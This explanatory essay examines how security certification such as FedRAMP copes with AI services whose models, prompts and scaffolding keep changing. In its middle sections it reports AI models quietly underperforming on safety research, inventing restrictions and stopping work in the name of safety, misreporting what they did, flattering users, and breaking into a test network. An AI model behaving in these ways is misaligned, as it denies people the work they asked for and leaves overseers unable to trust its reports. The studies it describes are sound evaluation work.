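# Certifying AI Models That Keep Changing

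## What a security certificate says about an AI service

Security certification lets a buyer rely on a product that the buyer cannot inspect. An assessor compares the product with a published standard and reports whether it met that standard on the date, or over the period, examined. This is usually called point-in-time certification, and it works best for products that don't change. Cloud services, which companies run on remote computers and sell over the internet, keep changing, and certifiers have spent years working out how to keep their certificates meaningful. AI services are cloud services too, and governments buy them through the same process, but they make the problem harder. A provider can change what users read by replacing the model, or one paragraph of its instructions, without changing any of the locks, logs or encryption keys that the assessor examined.

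### Who certifies and who accepts the risk

The running example here is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which the US government created in 2011 and runs from the General Services Administration (GSA), its central purchasing agency. Several bodies share the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards called controls (control AC-7, for example, covers unsuccessful login attempts). FedRAMP selects the controls that a cloud provider must address. An independent assessor, normally a firm that the provider hires, tests the service. FedRAMP then reviews the resulting package and certifies the service. Each agency that wants to use the service makes its own decision to accept the risk, called an authorization to operate.

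That last step matters more than the name "FedRAMP certified" suggests. FedRAMP states that it grants no authorization to operate and accepts no risk on any agency's behalf. Its certification means that a service has been through a standardised assessment good enough for agencies to base their decisions on. Until 2026 the programme also called its own approval an "authorization". *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that FedRAMP changed the word to end the confusion with the agencies' decision. Vendors and reporters still use "authorization" for FedRAMP's approval.

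A provider can follow one of two routes, Rev5 or the newer 20x. Rev5 is named after the fifth revision of the 800-53 catalogue. According to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), it required a provider to assemble hundreds or thousands of pages, hire an assessor and find an agency willing to sponsor the bid before FedRAMP would consider it. 20x drops the sponsor and replaces the long list of controls with Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes that the provider must show it meets, largely through automated checks. Under FedRAMP's official definitions (2026), Rev5 rests mainly on documented plans and 20x on measured outcomes. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027 and ends new Rev5 applications on 11 June of that year.

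Certificates on both routes come in four classes. For each class, the table gives the older label and the uses for which FedRAMP presumes the evidence is adequate.

| Class | Older label | Presumed adequate for |
|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Pilots, testing, and very low-risk uses such as handling public information |
| B | Low | Most low-impact agency systems, and some others with extra safeguards |
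| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high-impact ones with extra safeguards |
| D | High | Most agency systems at any impact level |

A class records how much assurance information the provider has committed to supply. The same guidance warns against reading the letters as grades for security, and some companies with first-rate security settle for Class A or B to keep their government prices near their commercial ones. The classes also differ from the old impact levels, which describe the agency's own system and the harm that would follow if its information leaked, became corrupted or went missing. So even on security, the subject it does cover, a Class C certificate is mostly a commitment to hand over evidence, which an agency still has to read before it decides.

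### One date or a stretch of months

Private buyers more often ask for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company had suitably designed safeguards in place on a specific date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether those safeguards worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For example, if a company's rule is that departing employees lose their accounts within a day, a Type I auditor reads the rule and looks at the system that enforces it, while a Type II auditor also samples employees who left during the period and checks when each account closed.

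Under FedRAMP's (2026) certification rules, an applicant for Class A must have completed an outside assessment within the past twelve months. The longer SOC 2 Type II audit qualifies, but Type I does not. The applicant must also supply any "bridge or gap letter", the company's own unaudited statement covering the months since the auditor's period ended. For Classes B to D, the independent assessment must be no more than three months old at the time of application, and the provider must have checked the whole package within the previous seven days. If the assessment is more than three months old but less than nine, an assessor may limit the review to what has changed since.

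All of these provisions are meant to bring the evidence closer to the present. A Type II report does this better than a Type I report, but the period it covers also ends, and anyone who relies on it afterwards is extrapolating. That seems reasonable for the closing of accounts, because an organisation that did it reliably from January to June has a habit that is likely to continue in July. It is much less clear what a reader could extrapolate about the service's answers if the provider replaced the model on 1 July.

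### The parts of a deployed AI service

"The model" is a loose name for what an agency buys. When an employee types a question into a government chatbot, a router may first decide which of several models should handle it, sending easy questions to a cheaper one. The service then puts a system prompt in front of the question, with the provider's standing instructions about tone, limits and subject matter. The employee usually never sees this prompt. A retrieval component may search the web or the agency's files and add what it finds. The model then turns all this text into a reply using its weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training. If the service has tools, the model can also run code, query a database or send a message as it works. Safety classifiers, usually smaller models, screen the request, the reply or both, and block some of them. Engineers use the term "scaffolding" for the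 software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts.

A change to any of these parts can change the answer. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies on the social network X. *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an article in the trade outlet FedScoop, linked the replies to an instruction that someone had apparently added to the system prompt, telling Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims. The company later removed the instruction. If that account is right, a line or so of text was enough to change Grok's replies without any retraining.

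The parts of an AI service may belong to different companies. CiOL's *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI* reports that Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, offers agencies its own Sonar model alongside GPT, Claude and Gemini, and connects these models to a web index and the agency's internal systems. Administrators pick the model for the task. GPT, Claude and Gemini come from other developers, each with its own release schedule. FedRAMP has started to make such dependencies visible. Since 2 November 2026, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026), each product's public listing has shown the third-party resources within its assessment scope and which of them hold their own certificates.

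Developers name their models in two ways. A snapshot is one fixed version, with an identifier that never points to anything else. An alias is a stable name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. OpenAI, for example, has sold "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", a snapshot, and "gpt-4o", an alias. Software that calls the alias can start getting a different model without any change to the customer's code. Calling the snapshot prevents that, but it fixes only the model. The provider may still edit a system prompt, retune a classifier or refresh a search index used with the model.

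### What FedRAMP examines

FedRAMP's assessments include these components. Its definition of an "information resource" covers hardware, software, code and cloud services, which is surely broad enough for a file of weights or a system prompt. But the assessor wants to know only certain things about them. For the weights, these are who can read or replace them, whether the system logs each replacement, and how fast the provider patches the machines they run on. The short list of indicators that every Class A applicant must address gives a fair idea of the programme's focus: logging changes, restricting network traffic, managing accounts automatically, moving away from passwords, reviewing staff training and incident procedures, and securing information. The Rev5 list similarly begins with account management, failed logins and remote access.

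The definition of a reportable incident has the same limit. Providers must report events that affect, or probably will affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, meaning the material that agencies put into the service. (Outages have a separate reporting process.) If an AI agent overwrites an agency's records by mistake, that might well qualify. If a chatbot invents a statute and cites it to a caseworker, on a plain reading the provider has nothing to report, because the chatbot hasn't leaked data or corrupted a stored file.

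One might expect something different where FedRAMP deals with AI by name. In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the agencies' heads of technology, asked the programme to move chatbots up the queue, and GSA announced a scheme for doing so. The criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published are short enough to give in full. A service must:

- offer single sign-on, automatic account provisioning, role-based access control and real-time analytics;
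- guarantee data separation, so that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission;
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have the council's recommendation;
- be on sale through GSA's standing price schedule;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

FedRAMP wrote this list only for "conversational AI engines". It contains no criterion on whether the engine tells the truth, which requests it refuses, or whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The only line that mentions a model concerns where learned information may travel. The list governs a service's place in the queue, not the certificate itself, so these omissions alone do not settle what the certificate covers. But the certification rules and the incident definition also suggest that it does not cover these matters.

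### AI services in the programme in late 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service to receive priority, and FedScoop reported that Perplexity was the second. In late October 2026, Perplexity announced a Class C certificate for its Enterprise and API Platform, the first full certificate under the final 20x rules. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* notes that agencies were already using the product under a limited pilot certificate, one of 26 that FedRAMP issued while it was still developing the framework. The new certificate covers live web search, so the certified environment includes a component whose contents change by the minute.

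ChatGPT still holds one of the pilot certificates, also at Class C. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* lists Google's Gemini for Government among twelve pilot certificates at Class B, and counts nearly 100 products in the process, including some from Anthropic. At that point there were seven Class A certificates and no full 20x certificates at Class B or D. Since 21 October the public marketplace has labeled pilot certificates, which is useful because the final requirements are stricter than those of the pilots.

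The certified version of ChatGPT changed within months. When OpenAI (2026) announced the certificate on 27 April, the most powerful models in the certified environment included GPT-5.5. The company said it would add features by notifying FedRAMP of significant changes, meaning those likely to affect the security of the service. By early August, agencies could use GPT-5.6 through the same certified product. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that this came weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. These changes may not have broken any rule. But an agency official who took the certificate in August as reassurance about the model would have been relying on an approval announced when GPT-5.5 was on offer, and on an assessment of matters other than the model.

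### The dispute over Grok

Readers do take a security certificate to mean that an AI service is ready for sensitive work. The clearest case is xAI's bid for FedRAMP High, the level now called Class D. In April 2026 the Department of Agriculture said it was "proud" to sponsor Grok, according to Fast Company's *Agriculture Department plans to use Grok, despite growing concerns over the chatbot* (2026). xAI must meet more than 400 security controls and undergo an outside assessment, a process that could take a couple of years. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* said such an approval shows that a tool is "ripe for the federal government's most sensitive workloads".

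The objections had little to do with security controls. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution pointed to biased outputs and said that approval would "undermine public trust" in the government's adoption of AI. More than 30 civic groups had written to the White House budget office in February about racist, false and sexually exploitative material. An assessor could carefully check all 400 controls without finding any of these problems. For example, if an authorised employee used the approved procedure to make the 2025 system-prompt edit, and the system logged it, then the safeguards on access and change all worked.

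In FedRAMP's defence, its job was never to judge how a model behaves. The civic groups had still sent their letter to the right recipient, since they were complaining that Grok fell short of the administration's requirements for AI purchases. Wirtschafter's point also holds, in a way. She was predicting how the public would react, and a security approval can damage trust in this way only if people take it as an endorsement of the chatbot. Vendors encourage them to do so. Snowflake, a data company, told agencies that bringing its AI tools inside a FedRAMP Moderate environment results in "governed, auditable and compliant AI output". Perplexity described its own certificate as a step in a commitment to supplying an "accurate" product, although FedRAMP had not certified accuracy.

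The AI safety team, in a different part of GSA, did examine Grok's behaviour. During 2025 it tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias and tried to reproduce the reported failures. The office of GSA's chief data officer then concluded that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency approves "model families" when they pass its sets of evaluations. By April 2026, Fast Company was writing of "failed safety reviews" and hesitant officials. These accounts are hard to reconcile from outside, and a FedRAMP certificate would not have helped even if xAI had already held one.

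A certificate can therefore fail to cover a model's behaviour either because behaviour is outside its scope or because its findings are out of date. A FedRAMP assessment carried out at xAI on the day of the antisemitic replies would have been current, but it would not have covered them because behaviour is outside its scope. GSA's safety team did assess behaviour, but only that of Grok 3 and Grok 4 as they stood in 2025, and one more edit to the system prompt could have made its conclusion wrong a week later. More frequent assessment does not correct the wrong scope, and findings made under a wider standard still start to go out of date at the provider's next release. Cloud certification has mostly worked on keeping findings current, through expiry rules, change notices and constant monitoring. It is still unclear whether these measures would work for claims about how a model behaves.

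## How an AI service changes after it has been assessed

A provider can change an AI service in many ways without changing its name. The line that someone apparently added to Grok's system prompt is one example. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into three layers. At the model layer, the provider changes the weights. At the system layer, it changes what surrounds them, such as the system prompt, the safety classifiers, the router, the tools, or the amount of computing the model may use on a request. The surface layer covers differences between the places where people reach the model. A company's chatbot may behave differently from its API, the connection through which other software calls the same model.

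A change at any layer is a silent update if it materially affects the service's behaviour and the provider has not publicly tied it to a named version and date. For example, a company that retunes a safety classifier without telling anyone has made a silent update, even though the weights have not changed. Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance rules mostly apply to the weights, while many changes happen in the system layer.

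### New weights under the same name

A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text, which takes months, and then adjusts it in a cheaper stage called post-training. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Because post-training is cheap enough to repeat, one base model can yield a series of releases. A developer may also swap a model for a smaller one trained to imitate it, or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Customers may not see these changes if their software calls an alias, a name that stays the same when the model behind it changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

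*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of this kind of change, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. One test gave each snapshot 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step and say whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what random guessing would score. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to four because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to reason and mostly answered "No". Over the same months, the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

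An earlier version of the study used only primes and found a larger drop. GPT-4's score on 500 primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a test in which the right answer is always "yes" cannot distinguish a model that checks numbers from one that always guesses "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers with no small factors and found that the March snapshot called nearly all of them prime and the June snapshot called nearly all of them composite. Even when a snapshot wrote out its reasoning, it listed the possible divisors and then answered without doing the divisions. They interpreted this as a change in behaviour, from one default guess to another, rather than the loss of an ability, because the model had never been able to check whether a number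 was prime.

The 500 composite numbers in the revised study don't fully answer the objection. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even, so a model could get many of them right by looking at the last digit. Their control, which removed the instruction to think step by step, is more informative. The March snapshot scored only 59.6% without that instruction, so most of its lead over June came from following it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well.

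How much this matters depends on what the certifier has claimed. A certificate stating that GPT-4 answers such questions correctly at least 80% of the time when asked in this form would have been false by June, regardless of how well the model could have done with a better prompt. If the claim is instead that a model cannot help someone break into a network, the certifier needs to know what the model is able to do. A change in behaviour is weak evidence of that, since a model that refuses or fails under one prompt may succeed under another.

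### An update that passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, all under the same name. For each update, engineers typically test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them and evaluate the resulting model. This time the adjustments included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

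The update went through OpenAI's usual review. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and a small share of users tried the new model and liked it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the in-house experts who chat with each new model before launch reported that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

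OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, its engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. So in less than a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and then the old model again. During each switch, two users asking the same question at the same moment could have received answers from different versions. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it had included too little information in its release notes.

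This is awkward for any scheme that relies on the provider's own tests. OpenAI followed its process, and the passing results were accurate for what the tests measured. An outside assessor who checked only whether the company had run its pre-release evaluations would have found that it had.

### How far successive versions can differ

GPT-4o's updates adjusted an existing product. Developers also replace a product's model with the next generation while keeping the product's name, as OpenAI did when the certified ChatGPT moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. Two comparisons from late 2026 give an idea of how much such a replacement can change.

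The first concerns breaking into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the task: starting from one machine with no login credentials, and given only the objective, the model had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password in the research division. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median cost per run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

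The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the router's set-up gave the models more access than intended. These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but they do less to weaken the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the same exercise. A better reason for caution about that comparison is that a test with one final goal makes gradual improvement look like a jump from complete failure to complete success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, used graded challenges and found a less absolute, though still very large, difference between the two models. Success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category.

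The second comparison concerns a fault that the older model didn't have. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on AI safety research without admitting it. It abandoned solutions that worked, or reported obstacles that did not exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account of the test. OpenAI's researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content and changed only the names, comments and documentation, to make one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. They then checked the model's work against a hidden list of items to score how much it had completed. Mowshowitz quotes the result in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the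 capabilities framing. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Excluding the runs in which Astra openly refused narrowed the gap only to five points. Also excluding every run whose written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt narrowed it to 0.75 points. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about work that superficially resembles misuse, and it found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research. The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to six points during it. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more reliable at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be correct, because a model can improve on what a developer measures while developing a new problem elsewhere.

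Tests sometimes catch the problem before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company told *The Wall Street Journal* the model was better at finishing complex tasks but less reliable about asking for permission and truthfully describing what it had done.

Smaller training changes can have side effects too. All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so fine-tuning it on a narrow set of examples may also change its answers on subjects the examples don't cover. While investigating Astra, OpenAI's researchers found one fine-tuning dataset that made the model more likely to invent restrictions on its permissions and to stop work in the name of safety. When they subtracted the dataset's effect from the finished model's weights, the gap between the two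 kinds of research disappeared, though they could not show that this dataset alone explained the underperformance. A certifier told only that "we fine-tuned the model on some additional examples" could not have foreseen these effects.

### The same weights in different scaffolding

At the system layer, the weights stay fixed but the provider changes what the model receives, what it can do, or how long it may keep trying, so the same snapshot can produce different results. Researchers have measured this most carefully for agents. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 assistant-style questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. He registered his hypotheses before collecting the data. The first scaffold was a plain loop of thinking and acting. The second split the work between a planner, an actor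 and a reviewer, all of them the same model, and the third made the model write a complete plan before using any tool. On the harder questions, accuracy differed between the best and worst scaffold by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by six points for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolding, but the results did not support this.

The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. The plain loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two, so part of the effect may come from the tools and not from how the scaffold organised the work. That uncertainty is a scientific problem, but it hardly matters to a certifier, because a provider that changes its scaffolding will often change the tools as well.

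Public leaderboards for coding agents show differences of a similar size. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a median spread of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst entries, among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds on the SWE-bench leaderboard, which is based on real software faults. Some of that spread comes from noise or more skilful teams, because repeat entries with nominally the same model and scaffold also differed, by a median of 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, three entries that named the same model and scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. Scaffolds evidently have versions too, and a scaffold's name does not identify the version any better than a model's alias does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects larger gaps, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when the scaffold changed.

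Other evidence suggests that changing the scaffold has little effect on accuracy. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an improved coding test, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, against 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. Accuracy barely changed for two of the three models, but the cost did change. One of the two, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

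The benchmark itself probably accounts for much of this disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks and got values from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. The lowest value is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58. Some evidence also suggests that scaffolding affects capability scores more than safety scores. Starace cites a large study by Gringras in which scaffolding had little effect on safety scores when the question format stayed the same. A change of scaffolding may or may not invalidate an earlier result, so the tests have to be run again to find out for a given service.

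The amount of computing a model may use has a similar effect. The UK institute, AISI, found in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that raising the usual limits changes both the measured ability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. The Zero Energy runs show how this could mislead an assessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every run after an hour would presumably have recorded that the model could not break in. A provider could later make that finding obsolete by letting its agents run overnight.

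### When the serving machinery fails

Between August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Many suspected that the company was deliberately lowering quality to cut costs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) states that the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributes the problem to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

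The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long documents. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August to how traffic was distributed across servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions were likely to go there too.

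The two later faults came from software that Anthropic deployed at the end of August. Both affected the last step of text generation, in which the system picks the next token from a list of probabilities. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the reply to a question in English might contain a Thai word. In the other, a change meant to make token selection more accurate exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Under some conditions the system then discarded the most probable token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

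Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gives a good final answer. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also varied between platforms, so the complaints seemed random. None of the three faults involved an intended change to a model, and pinning a snapshot would not have protected users, because the faults were not in the weights. Abraham and Bucknall's list of system-layer changes includes routing but not compilers or chips. The second and third faults belong on that list, and a certifier who used it unchanged would overlook them.

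### One model on several surfaces

The effect of the routing fault also depended on where customers accessed the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, which resells Claude, but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A federal agency buying through Google would have seen almost no sign of a problem that was obvious to Anthropic's direct customers.

Other differences between surfaces are permanent and intended. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same request may get an answer from one and a refusal from the other. Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon listed it until September. A company's chatbot can differ from its API in the snapshot, the system prompt and the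 classifiers, and the provider may switch models in the middle of a conversation. None of the seven companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored on this point disclosed which snapshot its chatbot was using at a given time. A test of one surface is therefore uncertain evidence about another, even on the same day.

### Four causes and what a certifier needs

The layers show where a change happened. What a certifier should do about it depends more on why it happened.

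When a provider makes a **deliberate improvement**, it knows in advance what it intends to change and when, so it can give notice and an assessor can test the new version before customers depend on it. Assessors shouldn't treat a change more lightly because it is an improvement, though. GPT-6 Astra's skill at breaking into networks came with a more capable model, and an agency might well have wanted a fresh assessment for that reason.

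An **unintended side effect** is harder to detect, because the notice will describe only the changes the provider intended. An accurate notice of OpenAI's April 2025 update would have mentioned user feedback, memory and fresher data, but not that the model would flatter users more. The certifier therefore needs to test behaviour that the update was not meant to change. As OpenAI found, even a large set of tests may not include one for the side effect that occurs, so some evidence has to come from use after release.

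An **operational fault** calls for something closer to incident handling. Once Anthropic's engineers had repaired the routing, customers again got the service the company intended, and earlier evaluations of Sonnet 4 were as informative as before, so reassessing the model would have added little. Customers needed to know when the fault occurred, which models and platforms it affected, and what share of requests, so they could check work done in that period. Anthropic's post-mortem supplied most of this, though only on 17 September.

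**Customer modifications** are mostly invisible to the provider. An agency can write its own instructions, connect its own files and tools, fine-tune a model on its own examples or, as with Perplexity's service, let administrators choose between models. Even a well-meant edit can matter. When OpenAI's researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap in GPT-6 Astra's work on safety research grew by half. A provider can hardly test every combination. Its certificate could reasonably cover the default configuration, perhaps with stated limits on what customers may change. Customers would have to test any changes beyond those limits themselves.

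Some changes fit more than one category. The GPT-4o update was meant as an improvement but made the model sycophantic, and a routine traffic adjustment turned Anthropic's minor fault into a serious one. Any rule that treats the causes differently faces a bigger problem, which is that people may learn the cause late. Six weeks passed between Anthropic's first routing error and its public explanation. During that time, customers could notice that the answers had got worse, but they had no way to tell whether the cause was a cheaper model, a botched update, a broken server or a mistake in their own prompts.

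## Expiry dates and periodic reassessment

The simplest way to keep a certificate up to date is to repeat the assessment on a schedule. An assessor who returns every twelve months doesn't need anyone to report a routing fault or a rewritten system prompt first. This helps when customers may wait six weeks to learn what happened, as with Anthropic's three bugs. Whether scheduled reassessment is enough depends on how much the product changes between visits and on what the certificate claims about it.

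### From three-year reauthorization to annual assessment

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets federal policy on information security, mostly through Circular A-130. The 1996 version required a responsible official to authorize each computer system in writing and reauthorize it at least every three years. For each reauthorization, staff put together a new package of documents, someone tested the safeguards, and the official signed for another three years, during which the system could change a great deal.

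In 2011 OMB told agencies that continuous monitoring could replace reauthorization every three years, and its 2016 revision of A-130 made this alternative, "ongoing authorization", official policy. The authorizing official now receives ongoing reports about the system and decides whether the risk is still acceptable, both at intervals the agency sets and in response to events. A full reauthorization is still possible, usually after a serious event.

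FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) requires each provider on the older Rev5 route to send agencies monthly reports and undergo an independent assessment at least once a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Time for a Change* (2026), expects Rev5 status to end by the close of 2028.

### What an annual assessment re-tests

The annual assessment is much smaller than the first one. The assessor tests a core list of controls that FedRAMP wants tested every year, plus any controls affected by changes the provider has made since the last assessment. The assessor also confirms that weaknesses the provider reported as fixed really are fixed, reviews those still open because the provider is waiting for a supplier or has asked for an exception, and checks whether controls marked "not applicable" now apply. No control may go untested for longer than the old interval of three years.

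A provider normally scans every machine each month for known software flaws, but it may scan a random selection if the agency approves and the assessor attests, at the annual assessment, that the selection represents the whole. FedRAMP treats 1,000 servers built from the same system image as one item, even halfway through an update, when only some of them run the newest build. If machines in the same group give unexpectedly different results, the provider has to explain why, and the agency may withdraw its permission to sample.

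Sampling servers from a group is sensible for checking patches, because the provider manages those servers together and will soon bring them all to the same build. It would mislead an assessor who wanted to know how a chatbot behaves. While OpenAI was rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o, two servers in the same group could have been running different models, and an assessor who sampled one would have learned little about the other.

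The three-year rotation also works badly for model behaviour. If an assessor finds in 2026 that a provider locks accounts after repeated failed logins, and nobody reports a change to that mechanism, the assessor can reasonably assume in 2028 that it still works. But if the assessor finds in 2026 that the model refuses to help with break-ins, the provider will probably have replaced the model several times by 2028. One set of weights produces all of a model's answers, so the assessor can't assume that any part of its behaviour is unchanged. A behavioural assessment would have to repeat nearly the whole test battery every time.

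FedRAMP's newer 20x route moves further from the annual inspection. *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, a draft FedRAMP released for public comment, proposed reassessing Low services every twelve months and Moderate ones every nine, looking only at significant changes since the previous assessment. A provider that had kept poor records of its changes might have to repeat the full initial assessment. The draft also barred assessors from relying on screenshots or other output from a single moment, except to judge whether the process that generates such output is reliable. Under this approach, assessors mainly examine the provider's own automated checks, so a service could hardly pass by preparing only in the week before an assessment. Applying the approach to a model's behaviour would first require the provider to have automated checks good enough to be worth examining.

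### The patched encryption module

FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, shows what can happen when a certificate is very strict about versions. These modules are the software or hardware that encrypts and signs data, and agencies must use a validated one when they protect sensitive information with encryption.

To get a cryptographic module validated, a vendor chooses a specific version and hires an accredited laboratory. The laboratory tests it, which includes running its algorithms on inputs with known answers, and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, run jointly by the US and Canadian governments. Government reviewers question the laboratory and eventually issue a certificate for that exact version on the systems tested. The wait can exceed a year. If someone later finds a flaw, the vendor may repair it in a day, but the certificate doesn't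 cover the repaired module because it is a new version. Until the programme has dealt with the new version, the customer can run either the validated module with a known flaw or the repaired module without a validation. A quicker procedure exists for fixes to publicly catalogued flaws, but the customer still has to wait for a decision after the patch is ready.

Ordinary development also moves faster than certification. Geomys, a firm that maintains the cryptography in the Go programming language, reported in its newsletter that version 1.0.0 of Go's cryptographic module had reached the review stage on 4 December 2025 and that the laboratory was still waiting for the reviewers' first comments. By the time of that newsletter, version 1.26.0 had already shipped with Go, and developers could select it with one setting.

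FedRAMP's current rules let cloud providers install the repaired version of a validated cryptographic module straight away, even at the highest class. *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) accepts either a module with an active validation or an "update stream" of such a module, meaning the later versions that carry its fixes. Class D providers must use one or the other when they protect federal customer data, Class C providers should, and Class A and B providers may. Providers in Class B and above must document which kind they use. The rules already apply to new applicants on the 20x route, and will apply to providers with existing certificates from 1 January 2027, with a grace period.

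On 5 October 2026 FedRAMP specified that the exception doesn't cover unvalidated algorithms introduced by an update. Go's version 1.26.0 contains one, a signature method called ML-DSA that is meant to withstand quantum computers. On a plain reading, a provider could rely on the update stream for the module's older functions but not for ML-DSA.

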